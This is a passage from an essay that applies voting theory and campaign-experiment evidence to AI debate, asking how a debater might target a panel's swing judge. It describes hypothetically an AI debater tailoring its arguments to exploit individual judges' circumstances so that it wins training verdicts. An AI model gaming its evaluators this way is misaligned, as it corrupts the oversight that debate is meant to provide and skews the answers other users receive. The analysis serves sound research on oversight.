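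In *Pivotal persuasion*, the later version of this work, Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019) add a personal cost of voting for the sender's side. They find that voters with low costs are the most likely to support that side when it is wrong. Private messages again succeed more often than public ones, but the sender cannot win with certainty if no voter, deciding alone and without persuasion, would have chosen the sender's side.

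In large elections, the limit can almost disappear. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Large Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) shows that when voters differ in their preferences and already have some private information, a manipulator can bring about any outcome with probability close to one, in some equilibrium, merely by adding information. Voters usually receive one of two informative signals, but occasionally nearly everyone receives a third signal that leaves the electorate almost evenly divided. A voter with an informative signal reasons that their vote matters only if the election is tied, and that a tie probably means the rare case has occurred. The manipulator decides what the informative signals mean in that rare case, and so controls how people vote in the usual case.

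The manipulator does not need to know each voter's preferences, and in one numerical example the effect appears with as few as 17 voters. But other equilibria exist, and when voters want nearly the same thing, the manipulator cannot succeed in all of them. The method also depends entirely on voters drawing conclusions from the possibility of a tie. A debate judge told only to name the side with the better case has no reason to think this way, so the sincere-voting results seem the better guide to a debate panel.

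### Public messages that win over different coalitions

With a public message about one claim, the debater always aimed at Lena. That result depends on the claim being either true or false and on all the judges agreeing which answer favours the ban. Alonso and Câmara (2016) show in *Persuading Voters* that when there are more than two possibilities, a sender can assemble different majorities even though everyone sees the same evidence.

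Their simplest example has three voters and a proposal that will benefit one of them, with each equally likely to be the winner. The winner gains 1.1 and the other two lose 1 each. Without evidence, each voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes against the proposal. If the politician revealed the winner, the two losers would reject it. Instead, the politician runs a test that reveals only one loser. The other two now have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so each expects a small gain and votes in favour. The proposal always passes by 2 to 1, and the test result determines which two voters form the majority. All three voters are worse off on average than if they had rejected it.

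There is no fixed swing judge here, because the evidence determines which judges form the majority. The same could happen in a debate on the car ban if the judges worried about different consequences and the debater could choose which uncertainty to resolve. The debater would not need private messages, and a list of the judges' initial leanings would not reveal the target.

Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule a politician's influence never benefits a majority of voters, and that it strictly harms a majority whenever the politician's best strategy requires different winning coalitions. This can happen even if all the voters would agree once they knew the facts. The result compares the politician's test with having no evidence, and it assumes the politician has no opponent.

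A stricter voting rule can lead debaters to provide better evidence. If the ban needed all three votes, the debater in the earlier example would have to raise Omar's confidence in the claim to 80%. Its best public study would give favourable reports in all 300 cases where the claim is true and in only 75 where it is false. The ban would win 37.5% of the time, and the panel would judge the claim correctly in 925 cases out of 1,000, compared with 700 under majority rule. Alonso and Câmara show that when voters rank the possible facts in the same order and would agree under full information, no voter prefers a weaker rule to unanimity. When voters disagree about values, unanimity can lead them to reject proposals that most of them want.

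### Aiming at the other side's supporters

*Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025) finds that a politician's best target is often a group that favours the opponent. In the model, voters learn about their own preferences from political content and vote only if their preference is strong enough to outweigh the personal burden of voting. The politician chooses who receives the content but cannot control how each person reacts to it.

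In one example, two voters lean equally strongly towards opposite candidates. If candidate A sends content to their own supporter, it will probably strengthen that voter's preference slightly, but it may weaken the preference a great deal. On average, the chance of a vote for A falls by about one percentage point. Sending the same content to the rival's supporter lowers the chance of a vote for the rival by about one point, so A does better to target that voter. When the distribution of voting costs is similar to published estimates, candidates in the model generally do better to target the other side's supporters. In *Distributive Politics with Vote and Turnout Buying*, Casas also finds that an incumbent who can both persuade and mobilise voters may do best in opposition territory rather than in swing or safe districts.

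Most of Eldar and Hidir's effect comes from people choosing not to vote, although some voters close to the middle switch sides. Judges on a debate panel normally have to vote, so that part of the argument does not apply to them. The politicians in Eldar and Hidir's model maximise their margin of votes, so majority rule is not the reason for the result.

The value of an unpredictable argument does carry over. Suppose an argument is equally likely to raise or lower a judge's log-odds by 1. If the judge had a 10% chance of voting for the debater, the argument raises that to 13.6% on average, because there was little support to lose. For a judge at 90%, the average falls to 86.4%, and for an undecided judge it stays at 50%. A risky argument about shop trade might therefore be worth trying on Omar even if it is as likely to annoy him as to impress him. In a shared transcript, the debater also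 has to consider its effect on Ruth.

### Two persuaders competing for the middle

All the models so far have one persuader. In 1957 Anthony Downs analysed two parties that care only about winning and can choose their positions freely. In the committee deciding how many days a week to close the centre to cars, Ruth wants seven, Lena two and Omar none. If one party proposes five days and the other proposes one, Lena and Omar vote for one day. The first party can then win by moving to two days, and its rival's best response is to propose two as well. Both parties end up at the favourite position of the median voter, Lena.

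Debaters with assigned sides cannot converge like this, but their arguments can move closer together. The pro-ban debater in the example offered to exempt carers and delay the start until the bus was running. Its opponent could have accepted that cleaner air matters and argued only that the city was not ready. If debaters choose their own answers, as in Irving and colleagues' version, appealing to the median judge could lead them to defend nearly the same answer. The judges would then learn little about the alternatives.

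Where parties should focus their effort also depends on what they are trying to maximise. Snyder (1989), in *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, compared parties that maximise their expected number of seats with parties that maximise their chance of a majority, and found that the two can behave in qualitatively different ways. When the goal is a majority, both parties spend more in the leading party's safe districts than in the trailing party's.

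The five-judge panel with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 has the same property. A small shift in the probability of one of the leading debater's supporters changes the chance of winning about seven times as much as the same shift in the trailing debater's supporter, because the leader has a majority to defend and its opponent can win only by breaking it. If the score were the average vote, the two shifts would have equal effects.

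### How well the theory predicts campaign visits

US presidential elections provide a test, because most states give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state. A state resembles a judge who casts several votes at once. *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy* (Strömberg, 2008) models how candidates should divide their time between states to maximise their chance of winning. They should favour states that are likely to be decisive in the Electoral College and have a close result at the same time. The first condition corresponds to a judge's pivot probability, and the second to the responsiveness of a judge near 50%.

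The correlation between predicted and actual visits across states was 0.9 in both 2000 and 2004. This somewhat overstates the model's success, since large states attract more visits under almost any theory. An early draft, *The Electoral College and Presidential Resource Allocation* (Strömberg, 2001), also compared visits per electoral vote. On that measure the correlation was 0.81 in 2000, but 0.58 in 1992, 0.25 in 1988 and 0.12 in 1996. Strömberg suggests that candidates in lopsided races may have aims other than winning, and may find it harder to tell which states matter. The evidence that persuaders target decisive votes is therefore strongest for close contests.

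The draft also shows why the state closest to an even split may be the wrong target. If one party leads 60 to 40 in national polls, the trailing candidate can win only if opinion shifts across the country, and such a shift would also carry states currently at 50 to 50. Given Strömberg's estimates of how much opinion varies, both candidates should concentrate on states where the leader is ahead by about 55 to 45. Similarly, if a good performance would move the whole panel, a debater that is well behind should prepare for the judge who would still be undecided if the debate became close.

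Strömberg (2024), in *The Electoral College*, reports that inequality in presidential campaign visits per voter more than doubled between 1976 and 2020. California and New York received the most visits in 1976 and none in 2020. The main cause was growing political polarisation between states, but better polling also helped candidates identify states they could safely ignore. Debaters that can forecast individual judges' votes would have the same reason to ignore most of the panel.

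### When rival efforts cancel

In Strömberg's model, both candidates choose the same allocation. If they have equal resources and their visits are equally effective, their efforts cancel in every state. Persuasion would then look weak even if each campaign had a substantial effect. Heersink, Peterson and Peterson similarly note that polls and vote totals record only the net effect of a campaign visit, which can hide movements in opposite directions.

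Suppose that, on the earlier panel with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a general argument adds 0.12 to every judge's log-odds, while a tailored one adds 0.2 to the middle judge's and nothing to the others'. The general argument raises a debater's chance of winning by about 3.5 percentage points and the tailored one by about 4.1. Each debater does slightly better by tailoring, whatever the other does. When both tailor, their gains cancel and each wins half the time, as they would if both used general arguments.

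Self-play makes this kind of balance more likely, since both sides improve together. But one side may have better material. If Lena's worry about reaching her father has no convincing answer, the anti-ban debater gains more from raising it than its opponent can recover. One debater may also know more about the judges or have the last word. In these cases, targeting changes who wins as well as how the debate proceeds.

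Even when the gains cancel exactly, both debaters have aimed their statements at the middle judge. Ruth and Omar hear less about what matters to them, and anyone who reads the transcript to learn about the car ban gets a narrower account. *Advertising Competition in Presidential Elections* raises this concern about campaigns, because an election under-represents what other voters want if candidates choose their messages with battleground voters in mind. Ma and McLaren estimated that, in US trade policy, the political process gives a voter outside the swing states 77% as much weight as one inside them. Their estimate concerns policy rather than arguments, but it shows that competition can leave a lasting bias towards decisive voters.

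### When rivals supply evidence

Competition has a different effect when each side can produce evidence that undermines the other's. In the first example, the pro-ban debater won whenever its study brought the judges' belief to 50%. An opponent who would otherwise lose has good reason to commission another study. If that study reveals the truth, half the time it will show that shops would lose trade, and the opponent will win.

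*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) extends this reasoning to senders with directly opposed interests who can run independent tests. For most preferences these senders might have, every equilibrium fully reveals the truth. When only two answers are possible, this holds as long as at least one sender cares about what the evidence reveals. If the truth were fully revealed, the pro-ban debater's chance of winning would fall from 60% to 30%, the probability that its claim is true, and it would gain nothing by targeting Lena.

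This is close to the hope behind AI debate, but it relies on strong conditions. Each side must be able to produce the relevant evidence, and the judges must interpret it correctly. Also, a dispute about whether cleaner air matters more than easy access has no hidden answer that either side could reveal. Competition can settle how the ban would affect shop trade, but the debaters can still compete for Lena's vote on everything else.

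Sun, Schram and Sloof (2024), in *Publicly Persuading Voters*, study several senders who provide public information about the quality of a reform. A lone sender often does best to disclose the exact quality if it falls within some middle range, and otherwise to say only whether it is above or below that range. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 10 and, acting alone, one sender would disclose exact values from 2 to 4 and another from 6 to 8. When the two compete, they disclose every value from 2 to 8 in the least informative equilibrium, including the values between 4 and 6 that neither would disclose alone. The main results concern large electorates, though under some conditions they also hold for small committees.

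But more disclosure does not always produce a better decision. The median voter's threshold decides a majority vote, while the total benefit to voters depends on the average threshold. Suppose Ruth supports a reform if its quality is at least 1, Lena if at least 2 and Omar if at least 9, and each gains the quality minus their threshold if it passes. If everyone knows the quality is 3, the reform passes by 2 to 1. Ruth gains 2 and Lena gains 1, but Omar loses 6, a net loss of 3. A planner who cared about the total would sometimes withhold information to prevent this. Sun and colleagues conclude that designers should also choose a voting rule that brings the pivotal voter's interests closer to the average voter's.

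### Majority rule on a question of values

If a panel is deciding a factual question, the only good reason to address the median judge is to make the verdict more accurate. On a contested question of values, there are other arguments for doing so. A majority verdict between two fixed positions on a line already follows the median judge's preference, so a debater that finds out what Lena could accept is doing what the rule encourages. Taking her objection seriously led to the exemption for carers, which arguably improved the proposal. The median can also be a fair compromise. If a committee closes the centre for two days a week, the median of its members' preferences, the differences between that and what each member wanted add up to seven days. Closing it for three days, the average preference, would raise the total to eight.

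That defence justifies giving weight to Lena's preference because it lies between the others, but it doesn't justify giving weight to facts about her that have nothing to do with the wider disagreement. She drives into the centre to look after her father, and another suburban driver in her place might have cared more about parking charges. The debate would then have gone differently, possibly with a different winner, even though the city and its residents were the same. If training then rewards the winning answer, one judge's circumstances influence the answers the model gives to people outside the panel.

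A small panel offers only limited protection against this. Suppose judges are drawn at random from a population whose leanings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard deviation is 0.29 for a single judge's leaning, 0.22 for the median of three judges, and 0.15 for the median of nine. Moving from one judge to three reduces the standard deviation by less than a quarter, even before a debater exploits the particular judge in the middle.

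The objection is weaker if many other people share the concern that moved Lena. Caring duties affect many households, so an argument about them may deserve its influence. A designer could test this by showing the same transcript to a panel of different judges. If the argument won only because of Lena's own situation, it should do worse there.

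## Campaign experiments: how far swing voters can be moved

Voting theory can show which judge's vote matters most, but not how far an argument will move that judge. Political scientists have measured a similar effect in elections, where campaigns spend heavily on voters they believe to be undecided.

### How a campaign experiment works

To measure whether contacting voters changes how they plan to vote, researchers take a list of voters, randomly assign some of them to receive a call, visit or leaflet, and later ask people in both groups how they intend to vote. The difference between the groups, allowing for sampling error, is the effect of the contact. The assignment has to be random because campaigns choose whom to contact, and the voters they choose may already differ from the rest.

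This also deals with the problem that rival campaigns' efforts may cancel each other out. The opposing campaign doesn't know who is in which group, so it treats both alike. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one side's extra contact while the other side campaigns as usual.

Nickerson (2025), in *Persuasion and Persistence*, describes an experiment that Barack Obama's re-election campaign ran in early 2012. Volunteers tried to phone about 350,000 voters in 19 states. A few days later, survey firms that knew nothing about the experiment questioned some of these voters and a matched control group. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 48.1% of the treatment group and 46.0% of the control group preferred Obama. But the volunteers had spoken to only 38% of the respondents they were meant to call. Dividing the 2.1-percentage-point difference by 0.38 gives the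 effect of an actual conversation, about five points, with a margin of error of about four.

Another design avoids the division by comparing only the people who answered the door. Canvassers visit both groups, but give one the political message and the other an unrelated one.

### The average effect of campaign contact

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing studies with nine of their own. The existing studies covered mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, television and online advertising in US elections. These are the pooled estimates from the existing studies, in percentage points of support.

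| Setting | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, immediate survey | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, later survey | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |
| Primary election | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |

The first row implies that late contact in a general election persuades about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman worried that the earlier studies of personal contact were imprecise, so they ran new ones with Working America, a canvassing organisation affiliated with the US labour federation AFL-CIO. With these included, the average effect of late personal contact was 0.6 points (interval −0.5 to 1.7).

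The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, so the canvassers were not simply bad at their job. Kalla and Broockman attribute the contrast to party labels. Most voters can follow their party in a general election, but primaries and ballot measures don't have labels to guide them. By the last weeks of a general election, voters have also heard the arguments they care to remember. This explanation fits the estimates, but the elections may differ in other ways that contribute to the contrast. The pooled estimate for primaries is also too imprecise to rule out zero.

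Early persuasion usually faded before election day. In four campaigns, researchers measured the effect of early contact immediately and again later. In three of those campaigns, they also tested the same kind of contact closer to the election.

| Campaign | Early contact, immediate effect | Early contact, later effect | Late contact, immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail in state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
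| Television adverts for Rick Perry's campaign for governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing in Ohio's 2016 Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing in a 2015 Washington state race | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

The effect of the television adverts disappeared within a week. The effect of the 2012 Obama calls lasted longer, and Nickerson found that about 80% of it remained six to ten weeks later. A survey at 12 weeks, still months before the election, found no effect.

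### When campaigns found voters they could move

Three campaigns that seemed to persuade people late in the race had invested unusually heavily in choosing their audience. In one of them, before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed individual voters to find those who shared its position. Many of these voters did not know that the Republican incumbent did not consistently share it. The group sent a mailing about his record only to those voters, and this moved their votes by 3.9 points. Most campaigns cannot find voters this way on a large scale because most people do not answer surveys.

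In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers left leaflets attacking the Republican governor over a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. An experiment suggested that the leaflets gained support among Black voters but lost it among white voters. The organisation had not expected this and removed many white voters from its list. In Ohio, it also used early results to choose whom to canvass, and its later visits raised support for the Democratic presidential candidate by about 2.8 points.

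*What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, Kalla and Broockman's brief for campaigners, gives higher estimates of this method's benefit. It reports that experiment-guided targeting produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition, and it credits the method with 9.3 votes per 100 conversations in another state's Senate race. But in the original paper, the estimated effect of the targeted canvassing across four races averaged only 0.9 points, with a margin of error of about two. These estimates also come from comparing changes over time between voters whom canvassers did and did not reach, which is weaker evidence than random assignment. Kalla and Broockman caution that exceptions like these could be statistical flukes.

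Once the North Carolina canvassers knew that a leaflet's message helped with some voters and hurt with others, they could stop delivering it to the second group, but a debater whose judges all read the same transcript cannot withhold an argument from some judges and not others.

### How much effects vary between people

A small average effect could conceal large effects on a few people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested this during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In 29 weeks between March and November, they showed new samples of Americans one or two current campaign adverts, or a car insurance advert as a placebo, and then asked them about the candidates. They ran 59 experiments on 49 political adverts, with 34,000 participants.

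The average advert changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale and vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, though the change in vote intention was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Effects differed little between attack and promotional adverts, between adverts from candidates and those from outside groups, and between battleground states and the rest. The experiments did not detect a larger response among independents than among partisans. The clearest effect on votes was among existing supporters. Pro-Democratic adverts raised Democrats' support for their own side by 2.7 percentage points.

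Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects on vote choice had a standard deviation of about two points, both across experiments and across groups defined by party and type of state. They conclude that campaigns should think carefully before paying to target or tailor adverts. To see why, suppose a campaign ranks voters by how responsive it expects them to be and contacts only the top tenth. If responsiveness follows a bell curve, the average effect on the people it contacts is roughly

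*m* + 1.75 × *r* × *σ*,

where *m* is the average effect on all voters, *σ* is the standard deviation between voters, and *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual responsiveness. With *m* at 0.7 points and *σ* at 2, perfect prediction would raise the effect to 4.2 points. A correlation of 0.3 would raise it only to about 1.8, and useless predictions would leave it at 0.7. If *σ* were 0.3, even perfect prediction would achieve just 1.2 points. Targeting the most responsive people therefore pays only when people differ substantially and the campaign can predict how.

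On these figures, prediction seems to be the bigger obstacle. A standard deviation of two points is small in absolute terms but almost three times the average effect, so a campaign that could identify the most responsive combinations of advert and audience would do several times better than average. But the characteristics Coppock and colleagues examined were of little help in identifying them, and people within the same broad group may differ in ways the experiments could not detect.

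The evidence that effects are uniform is also weaker than the published paper suggests. The paper tests whether effects on vote choice were the same in every group and reports a *P* value of 0.96, which would mean the results fitted uniform effects almost perfectly. *Errata*, a later list of the paper's mistakes, corrects this to 0.0961. The test still does not reject uniform effects by the usual standard, but it comes much closer. The equivalent test for candidate ratings clearly rejects uniform effects.

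In the earlier log-odds model, the same argument moves someone at 50% about 2.8 times as far as someone at 90%. When the average effect is under one point, the model predicts a gap of only about one point between independents and partisans. The measured gap between independents and Republicans was 0.9 points, with a standard error of two points. The experiments make a very large gap unlikely, but they are too imprecise to distinguish the log-odds model from one in which everyone moves equally far.

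If all three judges on the earlier panel (0.9, 0.5 and 0.1) move equally far, the middle judge is only 1.64 times as good a target as either of the others, rather than 4.6 times.

One online experiment did find a larger response among voters who supported neither party. Jacobs-Harukawa, in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, showed people one of five adverts attacking Joe Biden shortly before the 2020 election. One group saw a random advert, and another saw the one that a model predicted would work best on someone like them. Among the 586 nonpartisans who had not yet voted, the matched adverts reduced the intention to vote for Biden by 7.1 points more than the random ones. Partisans showed no significant difference. The result is suggestive, but it comes from a small subgroup questioned straight after watching, and it is not statistically significant under another standard model.

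### Are swing voters a real and findable group?

Polls can overstate how many voters change sides during a campaign. After the first debate between Obama and Mitt Romney in October 2012, Obama's nine-point lead in one pollster's surveys vanished. But the share of respondents who remembered voting for him in 2008 had also fallen, from 47% to 42%, so either people's memories had changed or different people were answering.

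Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, separated these explanations by interviewing the same people repeatedly through the Xbox gaming platform. They followed 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate. Obama's support seemed to drop by six points when they adjusted only for demographics, but by two to three points when they also adjusted for party, ideology and past vote. The rest of the apparent drop occurred because Democrats became less willing to take part for a couple of weeks.

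Only about 3% of people changed their stated choice around the debate. About 0.5% moved from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% moved the other way. More people moved from Obama to being undecided or supporting someone else. The small net shift was concentrated among independents, moderates and people who had not voted in 2008, so swing voters exist, but there were far fewer than the polls implied. A debater who faces a different panel each time could make a similar mistake by crediting an argument for a win that was due to the makeup of the panel.

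Persuadable voters are hard to identify in advance. Public records in many US states list a voter's party, which helps campaigns find their supporters. But Hersh (2015), in *Persuadable Voters in the Eyes of the Persuaders*, found that essentially no public, commercial or party data revealed who was persuadable. Campaign models often fail to predict even simpler traits such as race. *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (2018), given to a US Senate committee after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, reported that they misidentified which voters were Black or Hispanic about 25% to 30% of the time. Hersh expected predictions of personality or views on particular issues to be much less accurate, and noted that voters who receive an appeal meant for another group may punish the candidate for it.

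Hersh also criticised the usual definition of a persuadable voter as someone who will probably vote but whose choice the campaign does not know. This definition describes the campaign's ignorance rather than the voter's state of mind. A forecast about a judge can involve the same confusion. A debater might put Lena's chance of supporting the car ban at 50% because she is undecided, or because she has a firm view and the debater cannot tell which. Suppose her chance of supporting the ban is equally likely to be 95% or 5%. The forecast is still 50%, but in the log-odds model a small push changes her expected vote only about a fifth as much as it would if she were undecided.

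An undecided voter may be hard to move even when correctly identified, while someone with a clear preference may change it after learning one new fact. The Oregon campaign chose voters for their views on abortion rather than for being undecided, and many of them did not know the senator's record. On the car debate panel, Omar might be easier to move than Lena if his opposition depended on a mistaken belief about compensation for shops.

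Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied $8.9 million of anti-Trump social media advertising in 2020. It targeted two million voters in five battleground states who were classed as persuadable and had low or moderate levels of information. On average, the advertising had no detectable effect on turnout. But turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among those leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump, though the second estimate was no larger than its standard error. Voters whom the campaign had grouped together may therefore have reacted in opposite ways, depending on which side they already favoured.

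### Evidence from the 2024 election and since

Recent field experiments have mostly measured turnout or attitudes, not whether voters switched candidates. Cohen and Markovits's *Encouraging Crossover Voting in the 2024 Presidential Primary* tested a campaign in New Hampshire that urged likely Democratic voters to vote in the Republican primary against a candidate they feared. Among 83,800 voters without a registered party, the campaign raised turnout in the Republican primary by 1.6 points and lowered turnout in the Democratic primary by 0.5 points. This shows that a well-chosen audience will sometimes act on a suitable message, but these voters did not have to change their minds about either party.

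Reminders to vote had smaller effects. Vote Forward's *2024 General Election* reports that handwritten letters increased turnout by 0.16 points among people who seldom vote. In Texas, Thad Kousser and colleagues studied a public information campaign meant to increase conservative voters' trust in elections. The campaign raised neither turnout nor general confidence in elections, according to AAAS's news release on the study, *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. Similar messages had produced large positive effects in survey experiments, where people had agreed to take part.

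*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott et al., 2026) gives better evidence on vote choice, although its data come from the 2020 election. The experiment removed political adverts from some users' feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign. It included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, and found no detectable effects on political knowledge or polarisation. Allcott and colleagues estimate in a research brief for the Cato Institute that $1,000 of extra advertising gained a party at most 30 net votes, counting both new voters and people who switched candidates. But most presidential adverts on the two platforms went to a party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money, so the results are a weak test of what adverts aimed at swing voters could do.

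*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports four experiments, on the 2024 US presidential election, a 2024 Massachusetts vote on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Conversations of three to five rounds with an AI system moved people's preferences substantially further than political adverts usually do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants had agreed to have the conversation, which makes their position closer to a debate judge's than to that of a voter in an ordinary campaign, although nobody argued the other side.

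### From voters to judges

Many voters never receive a campaign's message, whereas a judge is paid to read the whole transcript. Obama's volunteers, for example, completed only 16% of the calls they attempted. But the estimates for canvassing already apply to people who answered the door, and the average late effect was still close to zero, so reading the whole transcript may not make judges much easier to persuade. Attention probably matters more for adverts and leaflets, which people can ignore even after receiving them.

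Familiarity may be a bigger difference. Late in a general election, voters know the parties and have heard most of the arguments, whereas a judge may never have thought about the question and may have no party label to follow. Ballot measures, where the average effect is 3.2 points, are so a better comparison than presidential elections. Even so, Ruth and Omar have firm views on the car ban, and a judge may recognise one side of a debate as the position of a party they support. The push in the earlier example moved an undecided judge by five points, more than the pooled average for any kind of election.

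Rival arguments, however, make a swing judge harder to move. A campaign can sometimes reach voters months before its opponent does, and the largest short-term effects in general elections came from early contact. In a debate, the opponent can answer an appeal to Lena in the next turn, before she votes. Kalla and Broockman cite earlier research in which hearing both sides limited, and often eliminated, the effect of how an issue was presented. But an effect that fades in a week is just as useful to a debater if the judges vote within the hour.

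The experiments also measure the effect of one more contact on people who already know a lot about the election. A judge may learn everything they know about an unfamiliar question from the debate, so the whole debate could have a much larger effect than a canvasser's visit. But the gain from targeting Lena is only how much better a passage aimed at her works than the best general passage, and a comparison with a placebo does not measure that difference.

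A debater may also find it easier than a campaign does to identify who can be persuaded. Because ballots are secret, a campaign must pay for surveys to learn whether it changed any votes. What worked in one election may also fail in the next. Debate training can record every judge's vote after every debate. With a fixed panel of AI judges, those records would provide the kind of evidence that Working America had to run early experiments to get.

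## Experiments with tailored messages

Some experiments compare a message tailored to the recipient with the best general message. This is the comparison that matters to a debater deciding whether to target Lena. Others compare the tailored message with a weaker alternative, which makes tailoring look more effective than it is.

### Three gains from knowing the audience

Suppose the pro-ban debater has three passages ready. The table gives invented figures for how many percentage points each would add to a judge's chance of voting for the ban.

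| Passage | Ruth | Lena | Omar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Carers | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Shop trade | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2.0 |

A debater that chose one of the three passages at random would gain 2.3 points per judge on average. If it tested all three and found that the passage about carers worked best overall, using that passage for every judge would raise the average to 3.0. Giving each judge the passage that works best on them would raise it to 4.7. The debater could also write a new passage for a single judge. If it learned that Lena visits her father every Tuesday and Friday, it could propose exempting regular family visits and perhaps gain six points with her instead of five.

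People often use "targeting" for three practices that need different information. Testing messages requires only a record of what worked. Matching messages to different kinds of people requires knowing how each kind responds. Writing for one person requires facts about that person.

The average gain from matching can also mislead a debater about a particular judge. The average in the table is large, but Lena adds nothing to it because the best general passage is already the best one for her. And because all the judges read the same transcript, the debater cannot show Ruth one passage and Omar another.

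### Testing messages and keeping the best

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, measured how much campaigns could gain from testing alone. They obtained every relevant experiment that Swayable, which tests adverts in online surveys, had run for Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. Campaigns therefore could not leave out adverts that had failed. The 146 experiments tested 617 video adverts on over 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either a campaign advert or a public service advert on a subject such as smoking, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

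| Elections | Average effect of an advert (points) | Standard deviation of true effects between adverts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The differences between adverts are small in absolute terms, but the standard deviation of their effects is about half the average effect. If effects follow a bell curve, the best of five adverts is about 1.6 times as persuasive as the average, and the best of ten about 1.8 times. A campaign gains less in practice, because it has to pay for the tests and the test results are sometimes wrong about which advert is best.

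To allow for those costs, Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical US Senate campaign. They assumed that untested advertising costs $200 for each vote gained, that producing another advert costs $15,000, and that each test respondent costs $2.50. The best strategy was to spend between 10% and 13% of the media budget on testing. A campaign with $1 million would gain about 5,000 votes without testing and 1,581 more with it, an increase of about a third. A campaign with $5 million would gain about 25,000 without testing and 15,197 more with it, an increase of about 60%. They also assumed that an advert that does better in a survey does proportionally better in the field, which nobody has tested directly for campaign adverts.

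Campaigns need these tests because they cannot recognise a persuasive advert by looking at it. Research assistants coded the adverts for features such as tone, emotion, speaker and use of facts, but only how hard an advert pushed its case predicted success consistently from one set of elections to the next, and that improved the candidate's rating but not vote intention. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, partly blames campaign staff, who are more political and more progressive than most swing voters and wrongly assume that what works on them will work on others.

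Hewitt and colleagues also found some evidence that adverts moved independents somewhat further than partisans, a difference that Coppock and colleagues had not detected in their smaller set of experiments. The result is consistent with the log-odds model, in which people near the middle respond more, but it does not show whether independents need a different advert.

A debater that selects arguments by their past verdicts runs the same kind of test. A new draft costs it almost nothing, whereas a campaign pays thousands of dollars for one. But a single verdict carries little information. Suppose a debater chooses among ten kinds of argument whose true effects on its win rate have a standard deviation of two points. If it knew these effects exactly, it would gain about 3.1 points over an average choice. If it picks the kind with the best record after 100 debates of each, it gains only about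 1.1 points, because luck accounts for most of the differences in the records. After 2,500 debates of each, it gains 2.8.

Such records are also more useful when the judges and questions stay similar. Hewitt and colleagues found that what worked in one election often failed in another, and what works for a debater on transport policy may likewise fail on medical ethics.

### Matching existing messages with groups

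If the debater records each judge's vote separately, it can learn what works on Lena as well as what works on average. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested the value of this extra information in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. Their study had two stages, which MIT News describes in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*.

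In the first stage, over 23,000 people took part in survey experiments about either a US immigration bill or a universal basic income. A control group read basic information about the policy. Everyone else saw one of many messages designed to change their opinion of it. This let the researchers measure how well each message worked, and they trained a machine-learning model to predict which one would work best on people with particular characteristics, such as party, age or ideology.

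In the second stage, over 5,000 new participants received one of the following:

- basic information only
- a message chosen at random
- the message that had performed best overall in the first stage
- the message that the model predicted would work best on someone like them

Comparing the last two groups isolates the gain from matching, since the best overall message already includes the gain from testing. Matching on one characteristic was about 70% more persuasive than giving everyone the best message. The advantage differed substantially between the two policies. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, matched messages on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single message. If the 70% figure is an average of the two policies, the gain for basic income must have been well below 70%.

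Tailoring messages to up to four characteristics worked no better than tailoring them to one. One likely reason is that smaller groups give noisier estimates. Suppose 400 people see each message and their answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. The average answer then has a standard error of 1.25 points. Splitting these people evenly by party raises the standard error to 1.8 points within each party, and splitting them evenly by four yes-or-no characteristics produces 16 groups of 25 people, each with a standard error of five points. When messages really differ by only a point or two, chance mostly determines which one scores best in a small group. A machine-learning model reduces this problem by using data from similar groups, but cannot remove it. Another possible reason is that one characteristic, perhaps party, already accounted for most of the real differences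 in how people responded.

The noise would be a smaller obstacle for a debater with a fixed panel, because the debater would not have to infer Lena's reactions from those of other suburban drivers.

Tappin and colleagues also tested targeting in which the campaign chose which issue to raise with each person. They found no advantage over showing everyone one well-tested advert, although both approaches did better than choosing without testing. In the earlier voting model, a debater could change who the swing judge is by choosing which subject to press. This result gives some reason to doubt that the debater would gain much by choosing a subject to suit individual judges.

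### Messages that a language model writes for one reader

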